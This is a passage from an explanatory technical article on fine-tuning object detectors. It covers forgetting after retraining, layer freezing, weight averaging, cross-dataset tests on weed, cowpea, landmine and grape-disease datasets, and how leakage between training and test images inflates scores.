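After full retraining on taxiways, the network was excellent on taxiways but almost useless on the roads it was first trained on. Changing from ordinary to curved roads lowered performance by only 12.5 points. Khan and colleagues attribute the difference to the position of the lines. A road usually has lane markings on the left and right, while a taxiway has one line in the middle, and the network starts its search from line positions it learned in training.

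The row for biases shows that not all of this is lost knowledge. Biases are constants that a layer adds to its outputs, and the head has only 1,330 of them. Changing these alone cut the F1 score on the original roads from 81.2 to 19.3, although the features from the backbone and neck did not change. F1 counts only lanes with a confidence above 0.5, so a general drop in confidence could account for much of the fall. Putting the old biases back would restore the original network.

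The team used this in their remedy, keeping the original layers and training a separate copy of the later ones for each type of image. A small classifier identified each image's type with at least 99.6% accuracy and sent the image to the matching copy. This added 0.31 milliseconds to a total of 9.82 per image. In a version with a smaller backbone, sharing the backbone and copying only the neck and head required 41% as many weights as three complete networks, but lowered the average F1 from 83.6 to 80.8. There was no forgetting on the original roads, because the layers for them never changed. However, the classifier was trained on only three types of image, so it would treat a fourth type as one of those three.

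The F1 score of 3.1 shows how far performance on the old task can fall while the score on the new task looks excellent. It is not a forecast for a retrained YOLO, because lane detection differs from drawing bounding boxes and 3,500 images is a fairly large set for fine-tuning.

### Why no single freezing depth works

The usual advice for protecting a pretrained model is to freeze some of its layers during retraining. Users mostly freeze the early layers, because these detect edges and textures, which are useful in almost any image. According to Ultralytics, freezing also speeds up training and uses less memory, but may slightly lower the final mAP.

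*An Analysis of Layer-Freezing Strategies for Enhanced Transfer Learning in YOLO Architectures* (2025) tested this with YOLOv8 and YOLOv10 on four sets of inspection images. The experimenters froze the first 4 blocks of layers, the whole backbone (9 blocks), or nearly everything (22 or 23 blocks). The best compromise between accuracy and memory depended on the images:

- freezing the backbone for power-line equipment and for simulated aerial views
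- freezing 4 blocks for an electrical substation with very uneven numbers of each class
- freezing nothing for birds' nests on transmission towers

Freezing nearly everything cut the peak memory for the smallest YOLOv8 from 2,143 to 901 megabytes on the power-line images. But on the birds' nests, it lowered the smallest YOLOv10's mAP50 from 62.9 to 5.5. The largest YOLOv10's score fell less, from 67.6 to 29.0, perhaps because it had three times as many weights left to train. The experimenters discarded all boxes with a confidence below 0.5 before computing mAP, so some of the drop may come from losing correct boxes with low confidence. They also tested only on the new tasks, so the results don't show how well freezing prevents forgetting.

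Bui and colleagues measured both. The table shows how many points of coverage each detector lost at IoU 0.7 with the fewest layers trained, with all layers trained, and at the worst setting. They left out settings that, by design, couldn't affect coverage. An asterisk means the detector hardly learned the new task, scoring below 10 mAP.

| Detector | Retrained on | Fewest layers | All layers | Worst setting |
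|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | Tabletop | 0.0 | 12.9 | 12.9 |
| YOLOX | Cars | 8.1* | 23.8 | 23.8 |
| OWLv2 | Tabletop | 0.7 | 52.2 | 52.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | Tabletop | 6.9 | 17.7 | 17.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | Cars | 37.0 | 30.1 | 37.0 |
| RF-DETR | Tabletop | 2.0 | 5.1 | 10.4 |
| RF-DETR | Cars | 6.9* | 12.0 | 43.6* |

Training fewer layers did less damage to YOLOX and OWLv2, in line with the usual advice. But RF-DETR did worst when only some of its layers were trained, and for Faster R-CNN on car images, freezing the backbone was worse than freezing nothing. Similarly, for the lane detector on taxiways, training only the head gave lower scores on both the old and the new images than training everything. One possible reason, which neither team tested directly, is that the few trainable layers have to change a great deal to make up for features that can't adapt.

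Retraining more layers doesn't always cause serious forgetting. The YOLO freezing study cites earlier work in which deeper fine-tuning of the smallest YOLOv8 improved its performance on a fine-grained task and left its accuracy on COCO almost unchanged.

Since no rule covers all these cases, Bui and colleagues recommend trying several depths and measuring both the in-domain mAP and the coverage for each. The user can then discard the depths at which the detector failed to learn the new task and choose among the rest. Trying one depth took them about half an hour on a single graphics card with 185 training images.

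### Mixing the old weights back in

Another way to reduce forgetting needs no further training. The user takes the pretrained and the fine-tuned model and averages them, number by number:

θ_mixed = α × θ_pretrained + (1 − α) × θ_fine-tuned

Here θ stands for all the stored numbers of a model, and α is the pretrained model's share in the mix. With α = 0.25, a weight that was 0.8 before fine-tuning and 0.4 afterwards becomes 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.5. The class layers keep their fine-tuned values because their size differs between the two models' label sets.

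Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks would normally produce a useless network. Averaging works here because fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and usually doesn't change them so much that networks with weights in between stop working.

Bui and colleagues tried this on three detectors with the tabletop and car images. Using a quarter of the pretrained model raised coverage in all six combinations of detector and image set. It lowered in-domain mAP by less than one point in four of them and by at most 2.47 points in the other two. Their figures imply that it recovered about 6 of the 10 points YOLOX lost at IoU 0.5 after retraining on the tabletop images, and about 10 of the 18 it lost after retraining on the car images.

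For YOLOX on tabletop images, mAP fell as the share of the pretrained model grew, from 80.0 with a quarter to 66.6 with half and 24.2 with three quarters. The best share also depends on how much accuracy the user will give up. When the group allowed an average loss of a quarter of a point, the selected α was about 0.15, and with five points it was about 0.36.

Part of the benefit comes from mixing the old running averages, or statistics, back into the batch normalisation layers. Suppose a feature averages 2 on COCO photographs and 5 on close-ups of cars. After retraining, the layer subtracts 5, so on an ordinary photograph the feature comes out 3 units lower than before, until the layer divides by the spread. If the old statistics are given a weight of one quarter, the layer subtracts 4.25. In YOLOX, the statistics accounted for about a third of the recovered coverage after car retraining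 and over half after tabletop retraining. Averaging only the trainable weights would miss this part of the benefit.

The standard advice for adapting a network to new images is to recompute its statistics on those images. When the group did this after mixing the weights, in-domain mAP was about the same as with mixed statistics, but coverage was 3.5 points lower on tabletop images and 2.2 points lower on car images. Restoring the old statistics completely wasn't a good solution either, because it lowered in-domain mAP by 14.5 points.

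Mixing the weights also isn't the best method for every detector. Penalising changes to the weights during training did better than mixing in 22 of 24 comparisons on Faster R-CNN, but worse in all 24 on YOLOX. If a user can train again, including some of the original pretraining images and then mixing the weights gave better results than mixing alone.

There is independent evidence that mixing helps detectors, although it concerns a different benefit. In *WiSE-OD*, Medeiros, Belal and colleagues (2025) retrained Faster R-CNN from COCO weights to find pedestrians in infrared surveillance images. They tested it on the original test images and on copies with 14 artificial distortions, such as noise, blur and fog. The table gives the mAP50.

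| | Original images | Average over distortions |
|---|---|---|
| Everything retrained | 93.7 | 56.4 |
| Head only | 91.8 | 71.0 |
| Head first, then everything | 92.2 | 70.0 |
| Half COCO weights, half retrained | 96.1 | 75.1 |

An equal mix gave the best results in both columns. Half was far too much for YOLOX on tabletop objects, probably because the COCO model could barely detect the new classes, scoring only about 2 mAP on them. Pedestrians are already a COCO class, and the COCO model scored 71.2 on them without any retraining.

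The results also support training the head first, which Kumar and colleagues recommended to avoid feature distortion but had tested only on classifiers. It lowered the score by 1.5 points on the original images and raised it by nearly 14 on the distorted ones. None of these methods was best in every condition. With strongly altered contrast, the mixed detector scored only 10.6, while the one with only a retrained head scored 51.5. As in the workshop-tool experiment, distorted copies can't replace a test with another camera.

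### When a narrow tool can afford to forget

YOLOX lost 63 points of coverage after retraining on blood cells, but this doesn't matter for a blood-cell counter whose camera is fixed to a microscope, since it has no need to find dogs. Forgetting may even help, because every box around something other than a cell is a potential false alarm. More generally, the loss is harmless as long as the user controls what appears in front of the camera and only the named classes matter.

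It is much weaker for a machine that moves. A weeding robot needs to recognise only three weeds to decide where to spray, but a child or a dog may be standing in the row. If the same retrained detector also has to stop the robot, its boxes around unnamed objects matter a great deal, and its score on weeds does not measure them. If it missed the child or dog, the software would give no warning and would report only that it had found no weeds.

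Even so, high coverage wouldn't make the robot safe. An object counts as found if any of 300 boxes fits it, and a robot that stopped for all 300 would never move, so someone would have to choose a threshold that separates real obstacles from the rest. Coverage of COCO classes also doesn't show whether the detector would box a fallen branch, which isn't a COCO class.

A safer design is for the robot to run the original detector for people and animals alongside the retrained one for weeds. This is possible because fine-tuning creates a new file and leaves the downloaded weights unchanged. It takes more computing power, but the smallest YOLO models are light enough that many machines could run both.

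Forgetting can also harm the narrow task itself. The infrared detector of Medeiros and colleagues only had to find pedestrians, both before and after the distortions. With strongly altered contrast, the fully retrained version scored 0, while the COCO model it came from scored 47.5. In artificial snow, the scores were 13.5 and 33.7.

In some cases, retraining isn't worth doing. Bui and colleagues also retrained a detector on 185 images with the 20 Pascal VOC classes, all of which the detector had already learned from COCO. Its score on the validation images fell from 74.2 to 55.3 mAP.

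## Cross-dataset tests: the same detector in a new field, site or camera

A farmer who retrains a detector on weeds probably doesn't mind if it can no longer recognise dogs, as long as it still finds weeds in the next field. An in-domain test can't show whether it will, but researchers can check with a cross-dataset test, in which they train a detector on one collection of images and score it on another from a different place. Many labelled collections are already public, so the test needs little more than computing time. In recent tests of this kind, detectors have lost anywhere from a couple of points to almost their entire score.

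### Seven weed datasets and 42 transfers

*A Multi-Dataset Benchmark of YOLO-Based Weed Detection in Precision Agriculture* compares seven public datasets. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained YOLO26s, the second-smallest YOLO26 model, separately on each dataset, then tested all seven detectors on every dataset. Because the datasets label different species, the researchers merged all the weed classes into a single "weed" class. They removed the crop labels but left the crops in the images, so a predicted box around a maize plant counted as a false alarm.

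| Dataset | Setting and camera | Images | Labelled plants per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CornWeed | Maize fields, camera on field machinery | 3,574 | 79 |
| ACRE | Maize and bean fields, robot with a camera pointing down | 1,000 | 57 |
| FoodCropsWeeds | Greenhouses and open fields | 1,176 | 6.7 |
| Weeds | Gardens | 4,203 | 2.7 |
| CottonWeedDet12 | Cotton fields, phones and digital cameras | 5,648 | 1.7 |
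| MultiWeedSpecies | Fallow land, GoPro camera | 905 | 1.5 |
| PalmerAmaranth | Fallow land, maize and soybean fields | 995 | 1.4 |

The plant counts for the first three datasets include crops.

The detectors' average mAP50-95 fell by about three quarters, from 60.3 on test images from their own dataset to 14.8 on the other datasets.

The best transfer was from MultiWeedSpecies to PalmerAmaranth, at 56.2, followed by CottonWeedDet12 to PalmerAmaranth, at 55.1. A detector trained on PalmerAmaranth itself scored 72.3. MultiWeedSpecies and CottonWeedDet12 both label Palmer amaranth, so these detectors had already been trained on the plant they were tested on. MultiWeedSpecies and PalmerAmaranth also seem to come from the same researcher, and may share a style of photography and labelling. The best result is therefore weak evidence of how well a detector would detect an unfamiliar weed.

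A detector's score can also fall simply because the new images are harder. If S(A→B) is the score of a detector trained on dataset A and tested on dataset B, the fall has two parts:

S(A→A) − S(A→B) = [S(A→A) − S(B→B)] + [S(B→B) − S(A→B)]

The first bracket is the difference in difficulty between the two datasets when each has its own detector. The second is the number of points lost by training on A instead of B. The cotton detector scored 89.2 on its own dataset and 55.1 on PalmerAmaranth, a fall of 34.1 points. The first bracket accounts for 16.9 points (89.2 − 72.3) and the second for 17.2 (72.3 − 55.1), so only about half of the fall is due to training on the cotton dataset instead of PalmerAmaranth.

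Every dataset serves equally often as A and as B, so differences in difficulty cancel out in the overall averages. The whole 45.5-point drop from 60.3 to 14.8 is therefore the average loss from training on another dataset.

This drop in performance depends on the direction of the transfer. The benchmark lists Weeds to CottonWeedDet12 among the stronger transfers, but not the reverse. Detectors trained on Weeds, CottonWeedDet12, MultiWeedSpecies and PalmerAmaranth did best on other datasets, while those trained on ACRE and FoodCropsWeeds did worse.

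One reason may be the size of the plants in the images. The four better training sets have one to three labelled plants per image, while ACRE has 57, so its plants probably take up much less of the frame. The software also shrinks ACRE's images from 2,046 pixels wide to 640, which would reduce a 60-pixel-wide seedling to 19 pixels. A detector trained on such small seedlings may not recognise a weed that fills half the picture. The researchers didn't test this explanation, and the datasets also differ in soil, species, camera angle and labelling.

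### New varieties, new years and new sites

To find out which differences matter, researchers have to change one at a time. *Can Synthetic Data Overcome the Generalization Limits of AI-Based Flower and Pod Detection* (Kamangir, Berlingeri and colleagues, 2026) came close to this with cowpeas, a legume crop. The team photographed plants at two Californian sites, Davis and Kearney, in 2022 and 2023. The same type of rover carried the cameras, and plant-breeding experts labelled the images by one set of rules. The team then fine-tuned YOLO11x, the largest YOLO11 model, from COCO weights to detect flowers (992 images) and pods (596 images).

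The table shows the mAP50 when the test images contained something absent from the training images.

| New in the test images | Training → test | Flowers | Pods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Both sites and years | 76.3 | 65.1 |
| Plant varieties | Both sites and years | 74.6 | 64.0 |
| Year | 2022 → 2023 | 65.7 | 51.6 |
| Year | 2023 → 2022 | 64.5 | 50.2 |
| Site | Davis → Kearney | 51.7 | 51.3 |
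| Site | Kearney → Davis | 67.3 | 48.2 |
| Site and varieties | Davis → Kearney | 50.6 | 53.8 |
| Site and varieties | Kearney → Davis | 60.8 | 45.0 |

The detector's score fell by less than two points on new varieties and by up to 24.6 points at a new site. Kamangir and colleagues conclude that a breeding programme with limited time for labelling should photograph more sites and years before it adds more varieties from the same field. This advice is useful for other crops too, though cowpea varieties may look more alike than varieties of some other plants.

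The experiment probably overstates the effect of the site somewhat, because a detector trained at one site presumably had fewer training images than one trained at both, which alone would lower its score. The study doesn't report how well a detector trained only at Kearney does on other Kearney images, so we can't separate the effect of changing site from the effect of having fewer training images, as we can for the weeds.

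The size of the drop also depended on the direction of the move. For flowers, performance fell by 24.6 points from Davis to Kearney but only 9.0 in the reverse direction. For pods, the move to Kearney caused the smaller drop, 13.8 points against 16.9, so Kearney is not just a harder site for detectors in general.

Kamangir and colleagues also measured how much the images differed, using brightness, contrast, sharpness, noise and features from DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network. The differences were smallest for new varieties, where accuracy hardly changed. They were larger for the move from Kearney to Davis than for the reverse, but the flower detector lost far less accuracy when moving from Kearney to Davis. Comparing unlabelled images can warn a user that a site is unfamiliar, but it doesn't reliably predict how much accuracy the detector will lose there.

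Artificially corrupting images isolates the effect of appearance more strictly, because the objects and their labels stay the same. In 2019, Michaelis and colleagues introduced COCO-C, which applies 15 kinds of damage, including noise, blur and weather effects, to COCO photographs at five levels of severity. In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026), Becker, Weiss and colleagues built a successor with 59 kinds of damage from three earlier collections. They note that severity levels aren't comparable, since even "Gaussian blur" at level 3 can differ in strength between two programs. In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026), the mAP of YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLO11 and the transformer RT-DETR fell steadily as severity increased. *VLOD-TTA* (2025) reports that the accuracy of YOLO-World, which finds objects from written names, fell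 almost to zero under severe noise or pixelation. Adapting the detector to the damaged images during use recovered some of the accuracy, particularly when the damage was moderate. These tests are an easy way to check for weaknesses such as poor handling of noise, but they don't include new species, backgrounds or viewing distances.

### Landmines in Italy and the United States

The weed and cowpea studies each used one YOLO model for their transfer tests. In *SULAND_v2*, Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026) compared 35 pretrained detectors on the same move from Italy to the United States. They fine-tuned each detector on 22,756 Italian video frames to find two kinds of small landmine lying on the ground, the PFM-1 "butterfly" and the PMA-2 "starfish". The mines were replicas or inert. They then tested each detector on 3,743 other Italian frames and on 4,436 frames from the United States,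 where the vegetation, slopes, camera angles and the mines' appearance differed.

The table shows eight of the detectors. Recall is the percentage of American mines that each one found at a confidence threshold chosen on Italian images. A user with no labelled images from a new country would also have to choose the threshold on images from elsewhere.

| Detector | mAP50, Italy | mAP50, USA | Recall, USA | Frames per second |
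|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv12-S | 90.8 | 47.0 | 39.7 | 401 |
| YOLO11-L | 90.6 | 52.9 | 43.0 | 294 |
| YOLO26-N | 87.4 | 23.5 | 19.4 | 639 |
| YOLO26-X | 90.2 | 47.7 | 31.6 | 190 |
| RT-DETR-L | 80.9 | 22.2 | 21.5 | 151 |
| D-FINE-L | 77.7 | 56.9 | 53.7 | 171 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 86.5 | 74.6 | 57.5 | 52 |
| RF-DETR-L | 88.0 | 79.9 | 67.5 | 22 |

All 35 detectors did worse in the United States than in Italy. The YOLO models lost between 37 and 64 points, while RF-DETR-L lost only 8. A team with only Italian images would probably have chosen YOLOv12-S, which had the highest score in Italy but missed 60% of the American mines. RF-DETR-L missed a third of them, which is far too many to call a field safe to walk on. Lekhak and colleagues recommend using cameras only to help decide where to inspect more closely, partly because a camera can't detect buried mines.

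It isn't clear why RF-DETR-L lost so little. It is a transformer, but that can't be the whole explanation, because RT-DETR is also a transformer and did about as badly as the weakest YOLO. RF-DETR's DINOv2 backbone, pretrained on a large collection of unlabelled images, may have helped. But two versions of Faster R-CNN, a much older design, also lost only 12 to 13 points, one with ordinary COCO weights and the other with an ImageNet backbone.

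The training method may have contributed. Lekhak and colleagues trained all the YOLO models and RT-DETR with Ultralytics' software at a base learning rate of 0.01, and RF-DETR with another optimiser at 0.0001. The learning rate controls how far the weights move at each step. Learning rates aren't strictly comparable across optimisers, but gentler training could have preserved more of the pretrained features, as the theory of feature distortion would suggest. The study didn't vary the training method separately from the detector, and it trained each detector only once. If a YOLO model fails at a new site, RF-DETR is a reasonable alternative, but retraining the YOLO model more gently is also worth trying.

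The American test set also has a higher share of frames containing a mine, at 81% compared with about 27% in the Italian set. This made the American test easier in that respect, and precision would probably be lower on real ground, where most frames contain no mine.

### When the labels follow different rules

The people who label a dataset follow rules, such as how tightly to draw a box or whether to label a half-hidden plant, and a detector learns the rules of its training set. If the people who labeled the test set followed different rules, the detector scores lower even when it finds the right objects.

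Suppose annotators left a margin of 10 pixels on every side of a plant in the training set, but none in the test set. For a plant 100 pixels wide and high, the detector draws a 120 by 120 box, and the IoU with the true box is 10,000 / 14,400, or about 0.69. If it found every plant this way with no false alarms, its mAP50 would be 100, but its mAP50-95 would be only 40, because its boxes would pass just four of the ten thresholds. The weed benchmark gives its transfer results only as mAP50-95, so some of the fall to 14.8 may come from boxes that were good enough for a weeding robot.

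Disagreement about what counts as one object lowers IoU far more. If one team draws a 100-pixel square box around a whole leaf and another draws a 40-pixel square box around a diseased spot on that leaf, the IoU is 1,600 / 10,000, or 0.16, which fails at every standard threshold.

Canoski, Spasev and colleagues (2026), in *A Dataset-Centric Benchmark of Deep Learning Methods for Grape Leaf Disease Classification*, trained one YOLO26s detector on each of two datasets. They kept only two classes, the grapevine diseases downy mildew and powdery mildew, which both datasets label.

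| Training set | Test set | mAP50 | mAP50-95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mildew symptom dataset | Mildew symptom dataset | 75.51 | 49.72 |
| Mildew symptom dataset | LDD | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| LDD | LDD | 37.10 | 20.79 |
| LDD | Mildew symptom dataset | 0.10 | 0.03 |

Both detectors worked on their own dataset and found practically nothing on the other. The annotators of the Mildew symptom dataset drew boxes around visible symptoms, often many small ones in dense foliage. *LDD* (2022) instead provides hand-drawn outlines of each object, on images from a company's databases, a public competition and web searches. Canoski and colleagues turned those outlines into boxes, which range from single spots to large affected areas. The two datasets also differ in distance, light, grape variety and class mix. Downy mildew makes up 84% of the labels in the Mildew symptom dataset but only 54% in LDD. mAP gives both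 classes equal weight, so this difference doesn't change the score directly, but a detector trained on few examples of powdery mildew may be worse at finding it.

Scores this close to zero in both directions are also a reason to check for mismatched class numbers, the likely cause of the near-zero score on lidar images. Canoski and colleagues state that both detectors used the same two classes, which makes a mismatch less likely. However, they don't give a score that ignores the disease names, and they trained each detector only once. The result is good evidence that a shared class name doesn't make two datasets compatible, but it doesn't show how much of the failure comes from how the leaves look.

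The landmine study measured the effect of labels much more directly. Lekhak and colleagues found many errors in the original dataset, including missed mines, loose boxes and labels that continued after a mine had left the picture. In the American part, the numbers for the two mine types were swapped. The team relabelled all 33,771 images by hand, then trained and tested five sizes of YOLOv8 with every combination of old and new labels. The table shows the average mAP50.

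| Training labels | Test labels | Italy | USA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 69.4 | 10.1 |
| Old | New | 60.4 | 38.4 |
| New | Old | 43.0 | 10.5 |
| New | New | 87.5 | 42.9 |

Detectors trained on the new labels scored 87.5 on the Italian test images with one set of test labels and 43.0 with the other, although the images, detectors and boxes were identical. Much of the apparent failure in the United States also came from the labels. Correcting the swapped numbers alone raised the first row's American score from 10.1 to 35.0.

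But better labels didn't remove the effect of the new country. The gap between Italy and the United States was 59.3 points when the old labels were used for both training and testing, and still 44.6 with the new ones. When tests used the new labels, training on them instead of the old ones added 27.1 points in Italy but only 4.5 in the United States. A team that tested only in Italy would have greatly overestimated how much relabelling improved its detector in the United States.

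A team can do a similar check on a small scale. The people who labelled the training images can relabel a sample from the new site by the same rules, without looking at the existing labels. If the detector scores much higher against the new labels, differences in labelling caused part of the fall. Scoring the boxes without regard to class names reveals swapped or confused classes, and separate scores for small and large objects show whether object size matters. Any remaining fall is more likely to come from differences in appearance.

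A cross-dataset test also requires two collections that don't overlap. Canoski and colleagues trained a classifier on grape leaves from PlantVillage, a plant disease collection, and it was 100% accurate on another dataset, New Plant Diseases. They then discovered that the second dataset contained all 4,062 of PlantVillage's grape images. On GVLiD, an independent set of vineyard photographs with the same four classes, the classifier was right 16.7% of the time, less than the 25% expected from random guessing.

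### Training on several sources

One possible remedy for a detector that fails in a new field is to train it on many fields. The weed researchers trained one YOLO26s on the training images from all seven datasets. Its average mAP50-95 over the seven test sets was 62.3, compared with 60.3 for seven separate detectors, each tested on its own dataset.

The combined detector did better than the specialised one on PalmerAmaranth (76.5 against 72.3) and slightly better on Weeds (82.8 against 81.5), but the two performed about the same on CottonWeedDet12 (89.0 against 89.2). On ACRE, the combined detector reached only 32.4. The researchers suggest that images from very different fields can sometimes dilute the training data or even make the detector worse.

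One detector that works about as well as seven separate ones is convenient for a company whose customers farm in all seven settings. However, the combined detector had trained on images from every dataset it was tested on, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would work in an eighth setting. The researchers could check this without collecting new images by training on six datasets and testing on the seventh, repeating this until they had left out each dataset once.

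### Adding a few images from the new site

Labelling some images at the new site is a more direct remedy. Kamangir and colleagues tried this with one, five or ten labelled images, with and without 1,000 synthetic ones. They made the synthetic images with a program that builds 3D models of cowpea plants and calculates how light falls on them, so these images didn't need labelling by hand. Ordinary renderings look too clean, so the team added noise, compression, exposure changes and other camera effects, and tuned these effects until the images' statistics were closer to those of real photographs.

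With no real cowpea images, the mAP50 for flowers at Kearney rose from 2.6 with standard 8-bit renderings and no camera effects to 22.8 with tuned effects and renderings that kept the full range of brightness. This was still far too low to be useful, but COCO weights without fine-tuning scored almost zero.

The next table adds real images from Kearney. The last column is for a detector trained on real images from Davis and none from Kearney. Each score from Kearney images is an average over ten runs with different images, because the choice of a single image can raise or lower the score.

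| | Kearney images only | Kearney and synthetic images | Davis images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, 1 Kearney image | 31.0 | 29.5 | 51.7 |
| Flowers, 10 Kearney images | 42.9 | 56.4 | 51.7 |
| Pods, 1 Kearney image | 8.9 | 35.4 | 51.3 |
| Pods, 10 Kearney images | 33.1 | 47.9 | 51.3 |

For flowers, training on five Kearney images plus synthetic ones gave a score of 51.8. Kamangir and colleagues describe this as matching the detector trained on real data, but that detector had never trained on images from Kearney and had already lost 24.6 points. With ten images, the score was still about 20 points below the 76.3 for a detector trained on images from both sites. The pod result is uncertain because the study reports 47.9 for ten images plus synthetic ones in one place and 36.1 in another, without specifying the type of synthetic image used for the lower figure.

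The method worked less well for a new year. With ten images from 2022 plus synthetic ones, the best mAP50 was 60.5 for flowers and 35.2 for pods. Detectors trained only on real images from 2023 scored 64.5 and 50.2 on the same task. Real photographs from another year helped more than a thousand synthetic ones, especially for pods.

Most teams would be best served by continuing to train a detector they already have from Davis on ten images from Kearney, or by mixing those ten into the original training set. The study didn't test either option, as none of its experiments combined real images from the two sites in this way. With about seven flowers per image, labeling ten images means drawing only about 70 boxes.

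Testing an adapted detector takes more labels than adapting it. The ten images used for adaptation can't also serve as the test set, and ten more would give only a rough estimate, particularly if they came from the same row on the same afternoon. A team that plans to label 100 images at a new site might train on 20 and test on the other 80, taken from different rows and days.

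## Audits of test sets: scores inflated by near-identical images

A team with images from only one source usually makes its test set by drawing some of them at random. This works if every image shows a different scene. It fails with video, because neighbouring frames are almost identical and a random draw puts some of them in the training set and others in the test set. The detector can then do well on a test frame by memorising the frame next to it. This is called leakage, and it can give a mediocre detector an excellent test score.

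### Why small video datasets are most exposed

Suppose a team labels every frame of a recording and puts each one in the training set with 80% probability. The chance that both neighbours of a test frame stay out of the training set is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so 96% of the test frames have an immediate neighbour among the training images. Keeping only one frame per second doesn't help much if the camera films a cow lying down.

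A thousand unrelated photographs contain few near-copies, so splitting them randomly does little harm. But if the thousand images come from five recordings, about 200 from each, then after a random split practically every scene in the test set also appears in the training set. The validation set overlaps with the training set in the same way, so validation scores don't reveal the problem either.

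The same thing happens without video when someone photographs one object several times. Jahan, Esha and colleagues (2026), in *Do Waste Classifiers Recognise Items They Have Never Seen?*, took 4,160 photographs of 172 pieces of household and medical waste. When they split the photographs at random, 155 of the 172 objects appeared in both the training and test sets. Of the 30 earlier studies of waste images they reviewed, 20 had split their data image by image and nine didn't describe the split.

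Test scores can also be inflated when the same person appears in both the training and test data. *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (2026) discusses a gesture recogniser that reached 99% test accuracy on recordings of only six people, with 10% of the data held out for testing. If all six contributed equally, each supplied about 17% of the data, more than the whole test set, so at least one person must have been in both sets. Leakage also affects other kinds of data. Kapoor and Narayanan found it in at least 294 papers from 17 fields, according to *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026).

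### Floating rubbish near Strasbourg

Grimmer, Wenger and colleagues (2025), in *A geometric and deep learning reproducible pipeline for monitoring floating anthropogenic debris*, measured how much a random split can inflate a YOLO score. They installed two cameras on the banks of the Steingiessen, a small river near Strasbourg. On 4 March 2025 they released bottles, plastic bags, polystyrene and wood into the water, for two hours in the morning at the first camera and one hour in the afternoon at the second. Kayaks also passed, as examples of floating objects that aren't debris. The dataset has 6,013 images and 12,637 labelled objects.

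The team first fine-tuned YOLO models from COCO weights with a random split of 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. They then retrained two of the models with a split that kept similar scenes together, which they made in four steps:

1. They ran each image through a pretrained YOLOv8 and recorded 256 feature values from a late layer, plus five numbers for the labelled objects and the time.
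2. They used t-SNE, a method that places similar items close together on a two-dimensional map, to arrange the images.
3. They used DBSCAN, which looks for dense groups of points, to divide the map into 53 clusters.
4. They assigned each whole cluster at random to training, validation or testing.

| | mAP50 | mAP50-95 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n, random split | 93.9 | 67.2 | 97.0 | 88.8 |
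| YOLOv8n, clustered split | 48.8 | 26.1 | 55.1 | 50.8 |
| YOLOv8n, clustered split with 20% empty images | 61.8 | 35.1 | 70.4 | 58.2 |
| YOLO11m, random split | 96.2 | 74.7 | 95.5 | 93.7 |
| YOLO11m, clustered split | 53.6 | 30.6 | 49.1 | 52.9 |
| YOLO11m, clustered split with 20% empty images | 64.8 | 40.2 | 70.4 | 63.0 |

Switching from the random split to the clustered split lowered mAP50 by 45.1 points for YOLOv8n and 42.6 for YOLO11m. Both models miss about half of the objects with the clustered split, although their scores on the random split make them look ready for use.

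Leakage may not explain the whole fall, because the new split also changed the training set and the mix of classes. The training set went from 601 to 424 labelled pieces of wood and from 824 to 465 boats. Wood and boats together rose from 12% to 25% of the objects in the test set. As with the grape diseases, the test mix doesn't change the mAP directly, but having fewer training examples of wood could well have lowered the score for wood.

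This can't explain the result for bottles, bags and other man-made debris. That class had slightly more training examples after the change (8,978 instead of 8,635), but the share of this debris that YOLOv8n found fell from 97% to 63%.

The result also depends partly on chance. Only about five of the 53 clusters can have gone into the test set, and another draw might have contained easier or harder scenes. Repeating the random assignment ten times would have shown how much the result varies.

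Even the lower scores may overstate how well the models would do on the river on another day, because all the labelled objects passed the same two cameras on one day, and some bottles may have floated past both. The two models still found every boat with the new split, possibly because the same few kayaks appear in many clusters.

Grimmer and colleagues point out that most published detectors of river debris rely on random splits, and some of these report an mAP50 of 88 or more. The Strasbourg detectors' scores are among the lowest, but this may be mainly because their test is harder.

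### Adding images without objects

Reflections and eddies on water can look like floating objects, so the team also trained the models with images of the empty river, taken on a cloudy day and a sunny day in February. They added these images in proportions from 10% to 40%. Both models did best with 20%, which raised mAP50 by 13.0 points for YOLOv8n and 11.2 for YOLO11m. With more empty images, recall and mAP50 fell.

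The team also added empty images to the validation and test sets. Empty images can only add false alarms, so they didn't make the test easier. The gain must therefore come from the training, although some of it could be luck. Not every result improved, as the share of wood that YOLO11m found fell from 60% to 48%.

Empty images take little work to collect, because a fixed camera produces thousands and nobody has to draw boxes, only check that the scene is empty. But near-identical ones can still end up in both the training and test sets. The Strasbourg empty images came from just two days, so if those days supplied both sets, the count of false alarms may be too low. It is safer to take the empty test images from days that the training set doesn't include.

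### Smaller losses with pretrained classifiers

Leakage doesn't always inflate scores by 40 points. Jahan and colleagues compared a random split of their waste photographs with one that kept all photographs of the same object together. The table shows the F1 scores, averaged over 23 classes.

| | Random split | Unseen objects |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T, ImageNet weights | 100.0 | 98.8 |
| MobileNetV3-L, ImageNet weights | 100.0 | 97.9 |
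| MobileNetV3-L, from scratch | 98.2 | 79.5 |
| Small custom network, from scratch | 96.9 | 81.4 |

The pretrained networks lost only one or two points, while those trained from scratch lost 15 to 19. With only 5 to 10 objects per class, the networks trained from scratch seem to have learned those particular objects more than the classes they belong to.

A random split can therefore hide the benefit of pretraining. ImageNet weights appear to add 1.8 points to MobileNetV3-L's score in the first column, compared with 18.4 in the second. Someone who ran only the random-split test could reasonably decide that pretrained weights weren't worth using.

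The Strasbourg models were also pretrained and lost far more, but the tasks are very different. Jahan and colleagues mostly photographed single items indoors, and their networks only had to name them. A river detector has to find small objects on moving water, where remembering the exact scene probably helps much more.

### Copies in public datasets

A user who downloads a dataset with a ready-made split may download the leakage with it. Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025), in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, audited 20 splits of seven public collections, including COCO and ImageNet. They used CLIP, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers, and calculated the cosine similarity between the lists for a test image (q) and a training image (c):

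similarity = (q · c) / (|q| × |c|)

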